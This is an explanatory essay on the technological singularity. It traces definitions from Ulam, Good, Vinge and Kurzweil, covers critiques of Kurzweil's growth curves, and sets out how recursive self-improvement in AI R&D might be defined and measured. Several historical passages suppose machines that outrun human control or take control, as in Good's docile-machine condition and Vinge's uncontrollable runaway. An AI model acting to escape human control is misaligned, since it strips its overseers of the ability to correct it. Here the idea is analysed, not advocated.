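# The technological singularity: whether machines can improve themselves faster than humans can follow

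## What does "the singularity" mean, and where did the definition come from?

The technological singularity is a hypothesised time when technological progress, driven by machine intelligence, advances beyond human understanding or control. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, futurists popularised it after 2000, and in 2026 leaders of several AI companies used the word to describe the present.

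Most people who look up the term find Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*. As of 2026, the article defines the singularity as a hypothetical event in which technological growth "accelerates beyond human control", changing civilization in unpredictable ways. In what the article describes as the most popular version, an AI that can upgrade itself enters a feedback loop in which more intelligent generations appear more and more rapidly, until the result is an intellect far beyond any human's.

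The idea combines three claims: machines improve themselves, progress speeds up, and at some point humans can no longer follow or control what happens. In the usual account each leads to the next, but any of them could be true alone. A program can rewrite itself a few times and then stop improving. Progress can speed up because companies buy more chips. A computer worm can spread beyond its author's control without becoming more intelligent.

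The article's wording has also changed. In a copy from May 2025, the singularity is a "point in time" when growth becomes "uncontrollable and irreversible". By 2026, the definition described an event, which can take years and needs no exact date, and no longer included "irreversible". Runaway growth that people later brought back under control would presumably count as a singularity under the 2026 wording, though it would not have under the 2025 wording.

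Neither opening sentence mentions comprehension. The closest word in the 2026 version is "unpredictable", but predicting something is different from understanding it. Meteorologists understand the weather well and still cannot forecast it a month ahead, while a beginner can safely predict that a chess program will win without following its moves. The Wikipedia article of the early 2010s did mention comprehension near the top, where it said that nobody can predict what happens beyond the singularity because a superintelligence would be difficult for "an unaided human mind to comprehend".

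### Models, training and superintelligence

The "machines" in these definitions could be anything, but in 2026 people who talk about the singularity nearly always mean AI models. An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question or a piece of code, into an output. Its output depends mostly on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and only a little on rules that a programmer wrote.

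Training sets those numbers. For a language model, the training software takes a stretch of text, has the model predict what comes next, measures how far off the prediction was, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Later stages reward the model for answers that people, other models or automatic checks rate as good. Nobody writes down the resulting skills, and developers cannot simply read them off the parameters.

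Developers usually freeze a model's parameters when training ends, so the model doesn't normally get smarter by answering questions. To get a better model, someone has to run more training, with new data, more computing power or a better method. AI R&D is the research and engineering behind that training: inventing training methods, writing and debugging code, preparing data, running experiments and judging the results. When people talk about AI improving itself, they mostly mean models doing some of this work.

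Human-level AI, a looser term, means a system that can do roughly the same range of intellectual work as people. The term implies a single scale of ability with humans at one point on it, which is a simplification because a system can beat every human at one task and fail at another that most adults find easy. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1997 definition, reproduced in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012), includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those domains. It leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious and whether it would run on a computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue.

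### Von Neumann's remark and the mathematical metaphor

The worry that machines might improve themselves is older than computers. Danaylov's collection starts in 1847 with R. Thornton, the editor of a religious magazine, who feared what a new mechanical calculator would do to schools. Thornton also wondered whether better versions might work out how to repair their own faults and then produce ideas "beyond the ken of mortal mind". In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that he expected thinking machines to overtake human abilities soon after they got started, and eventually to take control.

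This use of the word "singularity" comes from *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote for his friend and colleague. Ulam mentions it in one sentence of a passage about von Neumann's conversation and character. He recalls a talk about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

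Ulam's sentence is weak evidence for the famous attribution to von Neumann, because Ulam was paraphrasing, gave no date for the conversation, and did not make clear which of them chose the word. He mentions acceleration and a limit to human affairs, but not self-improving machines. A bolder line attributed to von Neumann describes progress becoming "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated", but Danaylov labels it "alleged", and nothing like it appears in Ulam's sentence.

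In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. The standard example is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero. Similarly, a quantity that follows 1/(T − t), where t is time, passes every finite level before the date T. Exponential growth never does this, because a quantity that doubles every year becomes enormous but is still finite on every date.

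To reach infinity at a finite date, the doubling times themselves have to shrink fast enough. The early-2010s Wikipedia article has a worked case, which its editors trace to a 1996 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that chip designers need 18 months to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves minds running on those computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next 18 months of design work take only 9 months on the calendar. The doubling after that takes 4.5 months, and so on. Since

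18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36,

infinitely many doublings fit into three years. No real computer could follow that curve to the end. What the mathematics gives is a date by which the formula must have broken down.

"Essential singularity" also has a technical meaning in mathematics. Within any distance of such a point, however small, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it cannot sensibly be extrapolated to the point. Ulam may have had this in mind. On the next page he describes von Neumann's way of forecasting political events as "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation is a method for extending a function beyond the region where it is known, and singularities obstruct it. But Ulam did not explain "essential singularity", and it may have been just a mathematician's figure of speech.

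### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea of self-improving machines came from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

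Quotations of the passage often leave out that condition. The early-2010s Wikipedia article and Danaylov's list both stop just before it. This changes the meaning considerably, because in the full sentence the benefit depends on human control, which depends on advice from the machine. Good still favoured building the machine. His abstract opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early, and he put the odds of one appearing within the twentieth century at better than even.

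Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably use vast artificial neural circuitry, and that a theory of how the brain works would partly explain its behaviour. He declined to guess how later machines, designed by other machines, would work: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The remark bears on whether humans could understand those machines, though he gave this point little emphasis.

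Good never used the word "singularity" for his intelligence explosion. Later writers did so freely enough that the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, could treat the two terms as names for the same thing.

### Vinge's black hole

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, tied the word to machines. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He thought that once a human-equivalent machine existed, the creative drive would no longer come from people, so the results would be in some sense unknowable. He turned this idea into a 900-word opinion piece for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists the piece as his "first in-print fling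 at the Singularity".

In that piece Vinge predicted that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He wrote that the transition that followed would be as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole, and that people would no longer understand the world beyond it. He was partly describing a problem for novelists, who now needed a nuclear war to hold back progress if they wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead. The passage is about whether people could understand the future. It doesn't mention a loop in which machines build better machines, and it gives no rate of progress.

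The image combines two features of black holes that later writers have often treated as one. At the centre, the equations of general relativity give an infinite density, which physicists generally take as a sign that the theory no longer applies there. The event horizon, further out, is a boundary that no light or other signal can escape, so nobody outside can see what happens inside. Vinge wrote about the centre in 1983, but the horizon suits his argument better because it limits what an observer can know and can exist without anything becoming infinite. The horizon's effect also depends on where the observer is. According to general relativity, a traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special when crossing it.

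Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that greater-than-human intelligence would drive much faster progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". For humans, the change would be "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He defined the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new ...". Exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time, so it has no singularity in the mathematical sense, and Vinge's metaphor kept only the idea that prediction fails.

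Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The four routes he described were AI, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces that join people closely to computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He also acknowledged that the singularity might never come, for instance if hardware progress levelled off because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work.

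Von Neumann seemed to Vinge to be "still thinking of normal progress". Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. He thought Good had understood how machine intelligence could run away but had not followed up the most disturbing consequence. Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

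Vinge also distinguished two meanings of "smarter than human." "Weak superhumanity" is a mind of human quality running at much higher speed. "Strong superhumanity" is a different kind of mind, though Vinge admitted he could not say precisely what it would be like. To show the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight.

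### Kurzweil and after

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the term with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. As Danaylov quotes him, Kurzweil defined the singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and far-reaching that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". Wikipedia's definition is similar in calling the singularity "irreversible" in its 2025 text and an "event" in its 2026 text, though Kurzweil describes a period of time.

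Kurzweil was also much more willing than Vinge to predict what would happen and when. He extended trends in computing under what he called the law of accelerating returns, and dated the singularity to 2045. According to his figures in the old Wikipedia article, by the mid-2040s the machine intelligence created in a single year would be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He expected machine computation to roughly match the capacity of all living human brains in the early 2030s, but held that this "will not represent the Singularity". He also expected people to merge with their machines, so in his account machines would not simply leave humans behind.

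The popular definition has since become looser. Kahn's (2026) article *Welcome to the singularity*, in the business magazine *Fortune*, describes a hypothesised turning point when AI drives technological change "faster than humans can keep up". This definition keeps the acceleration but leaves out self-improvement. Kahn also reports that Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, credits Vinge with a similar version, in which AI speeds up science to a pace that people will struggle to match. Vinge's 1993 wording is much stronger. People who struggle to keep up may still have a working understanding of the world, but Vinge expected them to lose it.

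## Do the different definitions describe the same event?

The definitions describe several different events, some of which could happen without the others. Under at least one definition, the singularity may already have happened. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit he founded, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the main meanings conflict. He divided ideas about the singularity into three schools, each with a core claim and a bolder "strong" claim.

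Kurzweil is the best-known member of the accelerating-change school. Its core claim is that technology helps to build more technology, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to the future. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, and that forecasters can therefore predict fairly precisely when something like human-level AI will arrive.

The core claim of Vinge's event-horizon school is that human brains have produced all progress so far, so minds better than human would make the future strange in a way that new gadgets alone could not. Its strong claim is that you would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable.

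Yudkowsky placed himself with Good in the intelligence-explosion school. The school's core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim adds that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and that intelligence rises rapidly until it reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky thought the three core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example was a forecaster who predicts the world of 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Moore's law is the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Under the strong event-horizon claim, nobody can make such a prediction. Under the strong intelligence-explosion claim, the prediction underestimates the pace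 of progress, because minds running at the speed of transistors would be doing the research.

Kurzweil and Vinge would date the singularity differently even if both were right about everything that happens. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has repeatedly said that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything that any human can do. That prediction does not conflict with Vinge's own dated forecast, but Kurzweil places the singularity in 2045. Vinge's singularity begins when machines pass human intelligence, which on Kurzweil's timetable would happen around 2029 or soon after, well over a decade earlier.

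Kurzweil also rejects the strong event-horizon claim. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that humans have enough power of abstraction to make meaningful statements about life after the singularity. He seems right that the strong claim goes too far, as the example of the chess beginner suggests. But his 2005 book borrows from every school, combining smooth curves, an event horizon and a cycle in which machines improve their own designs faster than unaided humans can follow. Yudkowsky called this kind of mixture "Singularity paste", and people still combine the schools this way. John Smart, whom Yudkowsky listed under accelerating change, wrote in 2026 for Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays* that learning machines had crossed the threshold of recursive self-improvement, an idea from the intelligence-explosion school.

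### Nine meanings

Three schools turn out to be a simplification. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings. Three of them match Yudkowsky's schools, and Sandberg agreed that those are the major groups. The others are:

- self-improving technology in general, with or without AI
- the emergence of superintelligence, by whatever route
- a phase transition, meaning a shift to a new form of organisation
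- a "complexity disaster", in which growing interconnection ends in a crisis
- an inflection point, where progress is at its fastest and starts to slow
- infinite progress in finite time, which few if any people consider plausible

Some of these definitions put the singularity in the past. One study in Sandberg's survey fitted an S-shaped curve to the history of physics and found its midpoint in 1925. If the singularity is an inflection point, physics had its singularity then. The economist Robin Hanson fitted the history of world output with three modes of growth that roughly match hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the first, every 909 years in the second and every 6.3 years in the third. If the singularity is a phase transition, humanity has already been through two and might be due for a third.

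Sandberg also described a singularity without any acceleration. In his scenario, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year from a very low level. For a long time people barely notice the progress, because they are bad at distinguishing between levels of ability below the human one. Then the machines pass through the fairly narrow human range and become superintelligent, which looks sudden even though the pace of progress never changed.

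People who agree on what "singularity" means can still have events of very different scales in mind. The word can refer to one machine pulling ahead of everyone else on a computer's timescale or to a whole economy changing over historical time.

### Kurzweil's law and his dates

Kurzweil offers far more data than Vinge or Good, so critics have had more to examine. His law of accelerating returns has three parts. First, an "evolutionary process", which for him includes both biology and technology, uses the methods from one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress grows exponentially. Second, success attracts money, which makes the growth rate rise too. Third, any one method eventually reaches its limits, and a new one replaces it.

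Kurzweil's best evidence is his plot of the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. The trend had already continued through four technologies before integrated circuits, so he expected it to survive the end of Moore's law, which he predicted would come by 2019.

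Growth in Kurzweil's model is super-exponential, meaning that the percentage rate keeps rising, but it never reaches infinity. Kurzweil (2005) wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that growth rates will be finite but so extreme that they appear to "rupture the fabric of human history". Sandberg noticed that this result depends on Kurzweil's assumption that the resources for computing grow at their own steady exponential rate. If growing knowledge also increased those resources, the same equations would give infinite growth at a finite date.

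For technology as a whole, Kurzweil estimated that the pace of progress doubles every decade. From this he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A smooth doubling gives somewhat less:

(10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

Kurzweil's figure fits if each decade is counted at the pace reached by its end (20 + 40 + 80 + … + 10,240 = 20,460). The gap hardly matters for his argument. Under the same rule, the pace in 2045 would be only about 23 times the pace in 2000 (2^4.5 ≈ 23). That would be extremely fast, but the curve would be far from vertical. He says the acceleration is itself accelerating, which would raise the number, but the billionfold increase in his forecast for the 2040s still has to come mainly from growth in computing power rather than the general pace of invention.

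Kurzweil based his 2029 date largely on neuroscience. In 2005 he expected a detailed understanding of every region of the human brain within two decades, software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and computers that pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s. The AI models of 2026 came mostly from training on text. His date could therefore be about right even though much of his reasoning was wrong.

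### S-curves and the "knee"

The physicist Theodore Modis thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the first part of an S-curve for an exponential. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he argued that every exponential in a real growth process is part of a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off at a ceiling.

Logistic and exponential curves are hard to tell apart early on. In logistic growth, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the quantity has reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the rate is still 99% of its original value, so noisy data would look exponential. Kurzweil uses the "knee" of the curve to mean the stage where a trend becomes noticeable and is about to turn explosive. Modis calculated that the knee can come no later than about 13% of the way to the ceiling, which means the quantity could still grow to at least nearly eight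 times its size at that point (1/0.13). In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he put the growth remaining after Kurzweil's knee at about tenfold, far short of a billionfold.

Kurzweil answers with the third part of his law, in which he agrees that each method follows an S-curve but says that the next method starts a new one. Computing followed this pattern through five technologies, which supports his view but doesn't show that there will always be a next method. Modis assumes a single ceiling for the whole process, while Kurzweil assumes that new methods will keep arriving for long enough. Past data cannot show which assumption is right, because both lead to the same curve until the ceiling is close.

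The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the simpler, and correct, objection that exponential curves have no knees. Moving along an exponential has the same effect as rescaling the vertical axis, so a bend that appears at 2005 on one graph will appear at 1985 or 2025 on another with a different scale. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar point in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. If you extend the graph by ten years, the part that looked vertical now looks flat, and a new vertical part appears at the end.

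Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but said that its consequences differ along the curve. Only a few thousand scientists cared when the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000. Its later growth from 10 million to 80 million followed the same curve but had profound effects. This defence is reasonable, but it means the knee is defined by its effects on society. Anyone who wants to date it has to say what level of technology transforms the world, which can't be determined from the curve alone.

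### The Countdown to Singularity chart

Kurzweil's most famous evidence is a chart in *The Singularity Is Near* called "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each milestone happened, from the origin of life to the personal computer, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, from the two billion years between the first life and complex cells to the 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

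In both of those examples the gap is roughly half the milestone's age. If that rule continued, each milestone would be half as old as the one before. As in the chip-designer example, infinitely many milestones would fit into a finite time, which here ends on whatever date the chart treats as "now". In 2005 Kevin Drum, a blogger at the *Washington Monthly*, extended the line and found that the singularity should be imminent instead of 40 years away. Kelly added that the chart would have looked the same in almost any period, so Benjamin Franklin could have drawn it in 1800 and found the singularity in 1800.

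Franklin would have needed a list with plenty of events from the decades just before 1800, but it is easy to write such a list by accident. In any century, someone who picks three important events from the past hundred years, three from the nine hundred years before that and three from the nine thousand before that will get a fairly straight line.

Kurzweil replied that it is not valid to extend a line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis, and that these charts were only meant to show that change has accelerated. If so, the "countdown" does not give a date, and the 2045 date is based only on the computing trends.

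The biologist PZ Myers has called many of the early evolutionary events among Kurzweil's milestones arbitrary. Kurzweil had tried to preempt this criticism in the book by combining fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and again found a rough line. The lists make it unlikely that Kurzweil deliberately chose milestones that fit, but they are weaker evidence against a bias that all the list-makers share. As Sandberg points out, people know more about recent times, and recent events seem more dramatic. The lists also may not be independent. Two of the fifteen are Modis's own, and critics in a 2006 journal discussion that included Modis disputed the independence of the data.

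Modis had drawn the opposite conclusion from these milestones. The best fit he found was a large S-curve, with the present about halfway up. His later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, compared the two forecasts. The exponential trend predicted major milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. His S-curve put the next one around 2033. The result depends on what Modis counts as a milestone. The neural-network design behind today's language models dates from 2017, and someone else might well count it as the milestone predicted for 2018.

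The argument about milestones bears on only one of the schools. Sandberg notes that historical data of this kind probably cannot support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because neither has to arise from an existing trend. In early 2026, a commenter on Kelly's newsletter raised a related objection, saying that the chart argument shows only that the rate of change is not special at any point on the curve. In what appears to be his reply, Kelly conceded that he had conflated the intelligence explosion with the phase transition, and that a phase transition could come "any day now".

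### Comparing the definitions

The table lists the main definitions. The last column is an attempt to say what would count against each one, since their authors mostly did not.

| Definition | Trigger | Shape of progress | What humans lose | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Each technology helps to build the next, and people merge with machines | Smooth, exponential or faster, always finite | Unenhanced people can no longer follow; enhanced people can | Computing per dollar stalls for many years and no new method revives it |
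| Event horizon (Vinge) | The first greater-than-human intelligence | Vinge expected a runaway, but the core claim needs no particular shape | Prediction and understanding | Superhuman machines exist, and earlier human forecasts of their effects keep coming true |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Machines that design better machines than people can | A self-feeding surge, not necessarily smooth | The intellectual lead, and control unless the machines help people keep it | Machines take over AI design and each round of improvement is smaller or slower than the last |
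| Phase transition (one of Sandberg's nine) | A new form of organisation appears | A jump between two regimes; it can happen more than once | Possibly their place as the highest level of organisation | Technology advances a great deal and society's basic organisation stays the same |
| Inflection point (one of Sandberg's nine) | Progress gets halfway to its ceiling | An S-curve, fastest at the singularity and slower afterwards | Nothing in particular | Progress keeps accelerating long after the supposed midpoint |
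| Popular definition (Wikipedia, 2026) | Technological growth accelerates | Accelerating, with no stated rate | Control, and probably prediction | Growth becomes very fast and people still decide where it goes |

Two invented cases show how much these definitions differ. In the first, research in every field runs ten times faster than today, and experts can still explain each new result. Vinge would not call this a singularity, because people's models of the world still work. It also fails the definition in *Fortune*, which requires change to be faster than humans can keep up with. Kurzweil's rate of one doubling per decade would take 33 years to produce a tenfold speed-up, so this case would be well ahead of his schedule, but he doesn't specify how fast change must be to count as "so rapid". By Good's definition, an intelligence explosion is under way if machines are designing better machines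 and the pace is still rising, even though experts can follow the results. A one-off gain from good software would not qualify.

In the second case, nobody understands how the leading AI works, and it improves by the same amount every year. Because its progress doesn't accelerate, this isn't a singularity as Kurzweil's school, Good's school or Wikipedia defines one. It might be one for Vinge's school, whose horizon arrives once the system is more intelligent than people and they can no longer predict its effects, much as in Sandberg's steady-growth example. Not understanding how the system works would not be enough, because people might still predict its effects correctly. People might also still be in control, since an operator can switch off a machine she doesn't understand.

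### What a usable definition needs

The computer scientist Grady Booch has complained that the singularity is so imprecise, and so loaded with history, hopes and fears, that "it's hard to have a rational discussion". The two cases largely support his complaint, and some academic definitions are also vague. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) describes "an event or phase" that will radically change human civilization, which would also fit the invention of farming. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* is more definite and treats the theory as fundamentally a claim about how fast machine intelligence grows. That fits Good's account but leaves out what Vinge cared about most.

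Booch's complaint applies more to the word than to the ideas behind it. Each of Yudkowsky's core claims is clear enough to argue about, and people can make them more precise. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* does this by distinguishing explosions by the feedback loops that drive them. In a software intelligence explosion, AI-driven improvements to software are enough for rapid and accelerating progress. The second type also needs AI to improve chip technology, and the third needs AI to improve both chip technology and chip production. Someone who says that an explosion has begun can then specify the type, and others can examine the relevant loop.

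A usable definition of the singularity has to make each part of the idea precise. "Progress" needs a measure and a starting point, because computing per dollar, scientific discoveries and economic output can move at very different speeds. The definition also has to specify whether the speed-up must come from machines improving machines, or whether more chips and more researchers would count. "Humans can't keep up" could refer to an unaided member of the public, a team of specialists, or specialists with AI assistants, and they could fall behind in prediction, understanding or control. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil describes AI as a way for people to expand how they think, so that they can consider things that were impossible for them a year ago. If people who have merged with machines count as human, humans might never fall behind in understanding.

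Finally, a definition needs a threshold that the world could fail to meet. For self-improvement, the threshold might be that AI systems do all the work of developing their successors, and that each of three consecutive generations delivers the same size of gain in less time than the one before, without extra chips. Researchers could check this in developers' records. Comprehension would need a separate test, such as whether specialists with a month to study a new system can explain why it works better than the previous one.

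## How does recursive self-improvement differ from AI simply getting better?

General capability growth means that AI systems become able to do more, whatever the cause. Recursive self-improvement is one possible cause, in which an AI system's work makes the next system better at that same work, usually AI R&D. A chart of rising test scores shows capability growth but not whether recursive self-improvement caused it, because scores would also rise if the developer had just bought more chips.

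In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy counted a system as recursively self-improving only if it "gets better at getting better". A system that runs faster because its owner added memory doesn't qualify. It would have to engineer a faster type of memory.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) applies the same idea to current AI agents, models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. Agents already help make training cheaper, but the research process behind those savings may not become any more efficient. If it doesn't, each further gain takes more human effort as the research gets harder. Recursive self-improvement "points the research process at itself" to make that process more efficient.

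### What goes into AI progress

AI progress depends on computing power, data, human researchers, algorithms (the methods for training and running models) and, increasingly, AI labour. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, estimate how fast some of these inputs grow. Computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and spending on AI hardware about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade. Better algorithms have meanwhile cut the computing power that a fixed level of performance requires, by a factor of about three each year. Together these give

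1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which Genewein and colleagues round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". This is the computing power that a developer would need to get the same results with the old algorithms.

On a logarithmic scale, chips and money account for slightly more than half of that growth (ln 3.75 / ln 11.25 ≈ 55%). Models would therefore have improved a good deal over the decade even if algorithms had not changed, but that would not have counted as self-improvement.

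AI labour enters this multiplication through the other inputs, for example when a model writes training code, produces training data or improves a chip's circuits. Because it has no factor of its own, finding its share requires estimating what would have happened without it.

### The counterfactual test

Suppose a developer loses all AI help with its R&D but keeps everything else. Its progress will slow if AI was contributing to it, and otherwise continue at the same pace.

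In April 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, compared two versions of this test, one that removes the AIs and one that removes the humans. The two losses don't have to add up to 100%, because people and machines depend on each other. In her farming example, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, and would fall by 100% without people.

A slowdown when something is taken away is not enough to establish recursion. Farmers would slow down without tractors, but tractors don't design better tractors. An AI company would slow down badly without electricity, too. The test must also measure whether each gain increases AI's next contribution. One way to find out is to replace only the newest model with its predecessor. If researchers would then make slower progress on the same problems, the improvement has fed back into research.

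It matters that the problems are the same, because research tends to get harder. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates "recursive gain", the amount by which better AI raises later research productivity, from "frontier hardness", the fall in productivity as the easier improvements run out. A laboratory whose pace never changes could still have strong recursive gain, cancelled by rising difficulty.

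No company is likely to give up its best tool for a year to run this test properly. The result would also depend on how long the AI was gone, since engineers who had stopped writing code by hand would struggle in the first month and then adapt. Removing AI that does research would also free the chips it runs on for other experiments, which would make up for some of the loss. The test is still useful because it defines the contribution from AI that people are trying to estimate.

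### Two laboratories with the same results

Two hypothetical laboratories, Alder and Birch, start with identical models. In each, human researchers find better algorithms that alone would multiply effective compute by 1.5 in a year. Alder also doubles its computing power. Birch buys no chips, but its AI systems find further improvements that double its effective compute on top of the human researchers' gains. After a year, both have 1.5 × 2 = 3 times the effective compute they started with, and their new models get the same scores.

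The table shows how the next two years might go. Each figure is a multiple of the starting level.

| | After year 1 | After year 2 | After year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder buys no more chips | 3 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Alder doubles its chips every year | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Birch's AI contribution shrinks (×2, ×1.5, ×1.25) | 3 | 6.8 | 12.7 |
| Birch's AI contribution stays the same (×2 every year) | 3 | 9 | 27 |
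| Birch's AI contribution grows (×2, ×3, ×4.5) | 3 | 13.5 | 91 |

If Alder stops buying chips, its progress diverges from Birch's at the start of the second year. If Alder keeps buying and AI's contribution at Birch stays steady, someone who sees only their models can't tell the two apart, even after three years. Their accounts would show the difference, since by then Alder owns eight times as many chips as it started with and Birch has bought none. While Alder keeps buying, Birch pulls ahead only if its AI contribution grows, and falls behind if that contribution shrinks, even though AI is doing real research there.

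After the first year, Alder has a model as good as Birch's and could also start using it for research. With twice the chips, it could run about twice as many AI researchers and might well overtake Birch. Whether a loop exists depends on how a laboratory uses its model, so testing the model alone won't settle it.

### A loop without general gains

A system can also improve itself repeatedly without becoming more capable in general. Yampolskiy's example is a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. He guessed that if someone applied it to its own code, the first pass might make it 20% faster and the second another 3%, and that after a few more passes it would stop improving. The program improves itself without human help, but it has only the tricks its programmers gave it, so it soon runs out of places to use them and gets no better at anything else.

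*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of update to a robot system. A "capability-level" update changes the parts that carry out tasks. A "meta-level" update changes how the system improves, for instance its training curriculum or its rule for selecting the best attempts, and the change carries over to later rounds of improvement. A robot that practises a grasp until it rarely drops anything has had only capability-level updates. If it also works out a better way to practise and uses that method to learn the next skill, it has had a meta-level update.

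Even a narrow gain can contribute to recursive self-improvement if someone reinvests it. Suppose a model halves its running costs by rewriting the software that runs it. Its answers are no better, but if the laboratory spends the savings on twice as many AI researchers, the next improvement may come sooner.

### Competing definitions

Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the concept of recursive self-improvement along with what he called "seed AI". Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes his description of an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The entry *Seed AI* on the web forum LessWrong describes a general AI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human intervention, probably starting with very little intelligence and eventually reaching or passing the human level. According to *Self-Reference in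 Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky required the changes to increase the system's ability to improve, not just its performance on tasks.

The term "seed AI" describes today's language models awkwardly, because rewriting the code around a model's parameters doesn't change the parameters. The LessWrong post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* therefore distinguishes an easy version from a hard one. In the easy version, AI researchers replace human researchers and build a better AI, as if GPT-5 trained GPT-6. In the hard version, GPT-5 would make itself more efficient while keeping all its memories and goals. The post suggests that neural networks may be incapable of this. AI companies are pursuing something much closer to the easy version.

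Yudkowsky argued in his 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement* that when a process good at developing other processes is turned on itself, it should either "flatline" or "FOOM", his word for a sudden explosion. He considered progress at anything like a human pace extremely unlikely. A moderate speed-up at a laboratory where people still choose the experiments wouldn't refute him, because the process there isn't working only on itself.

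The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term much more broadly in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026). His definition covers everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. It includes an AI editing its own files or building an entirely new system, whether the gains explode, speed up progress by a fixed multiple, or quickly fade.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". The report also describes a future in which AI does most of the development while humans set research directions and judge results, and productivity gains compound. Anthropic lists this future separately from recursive self-improvement, but Ord would count it as recursive self-improvement too.

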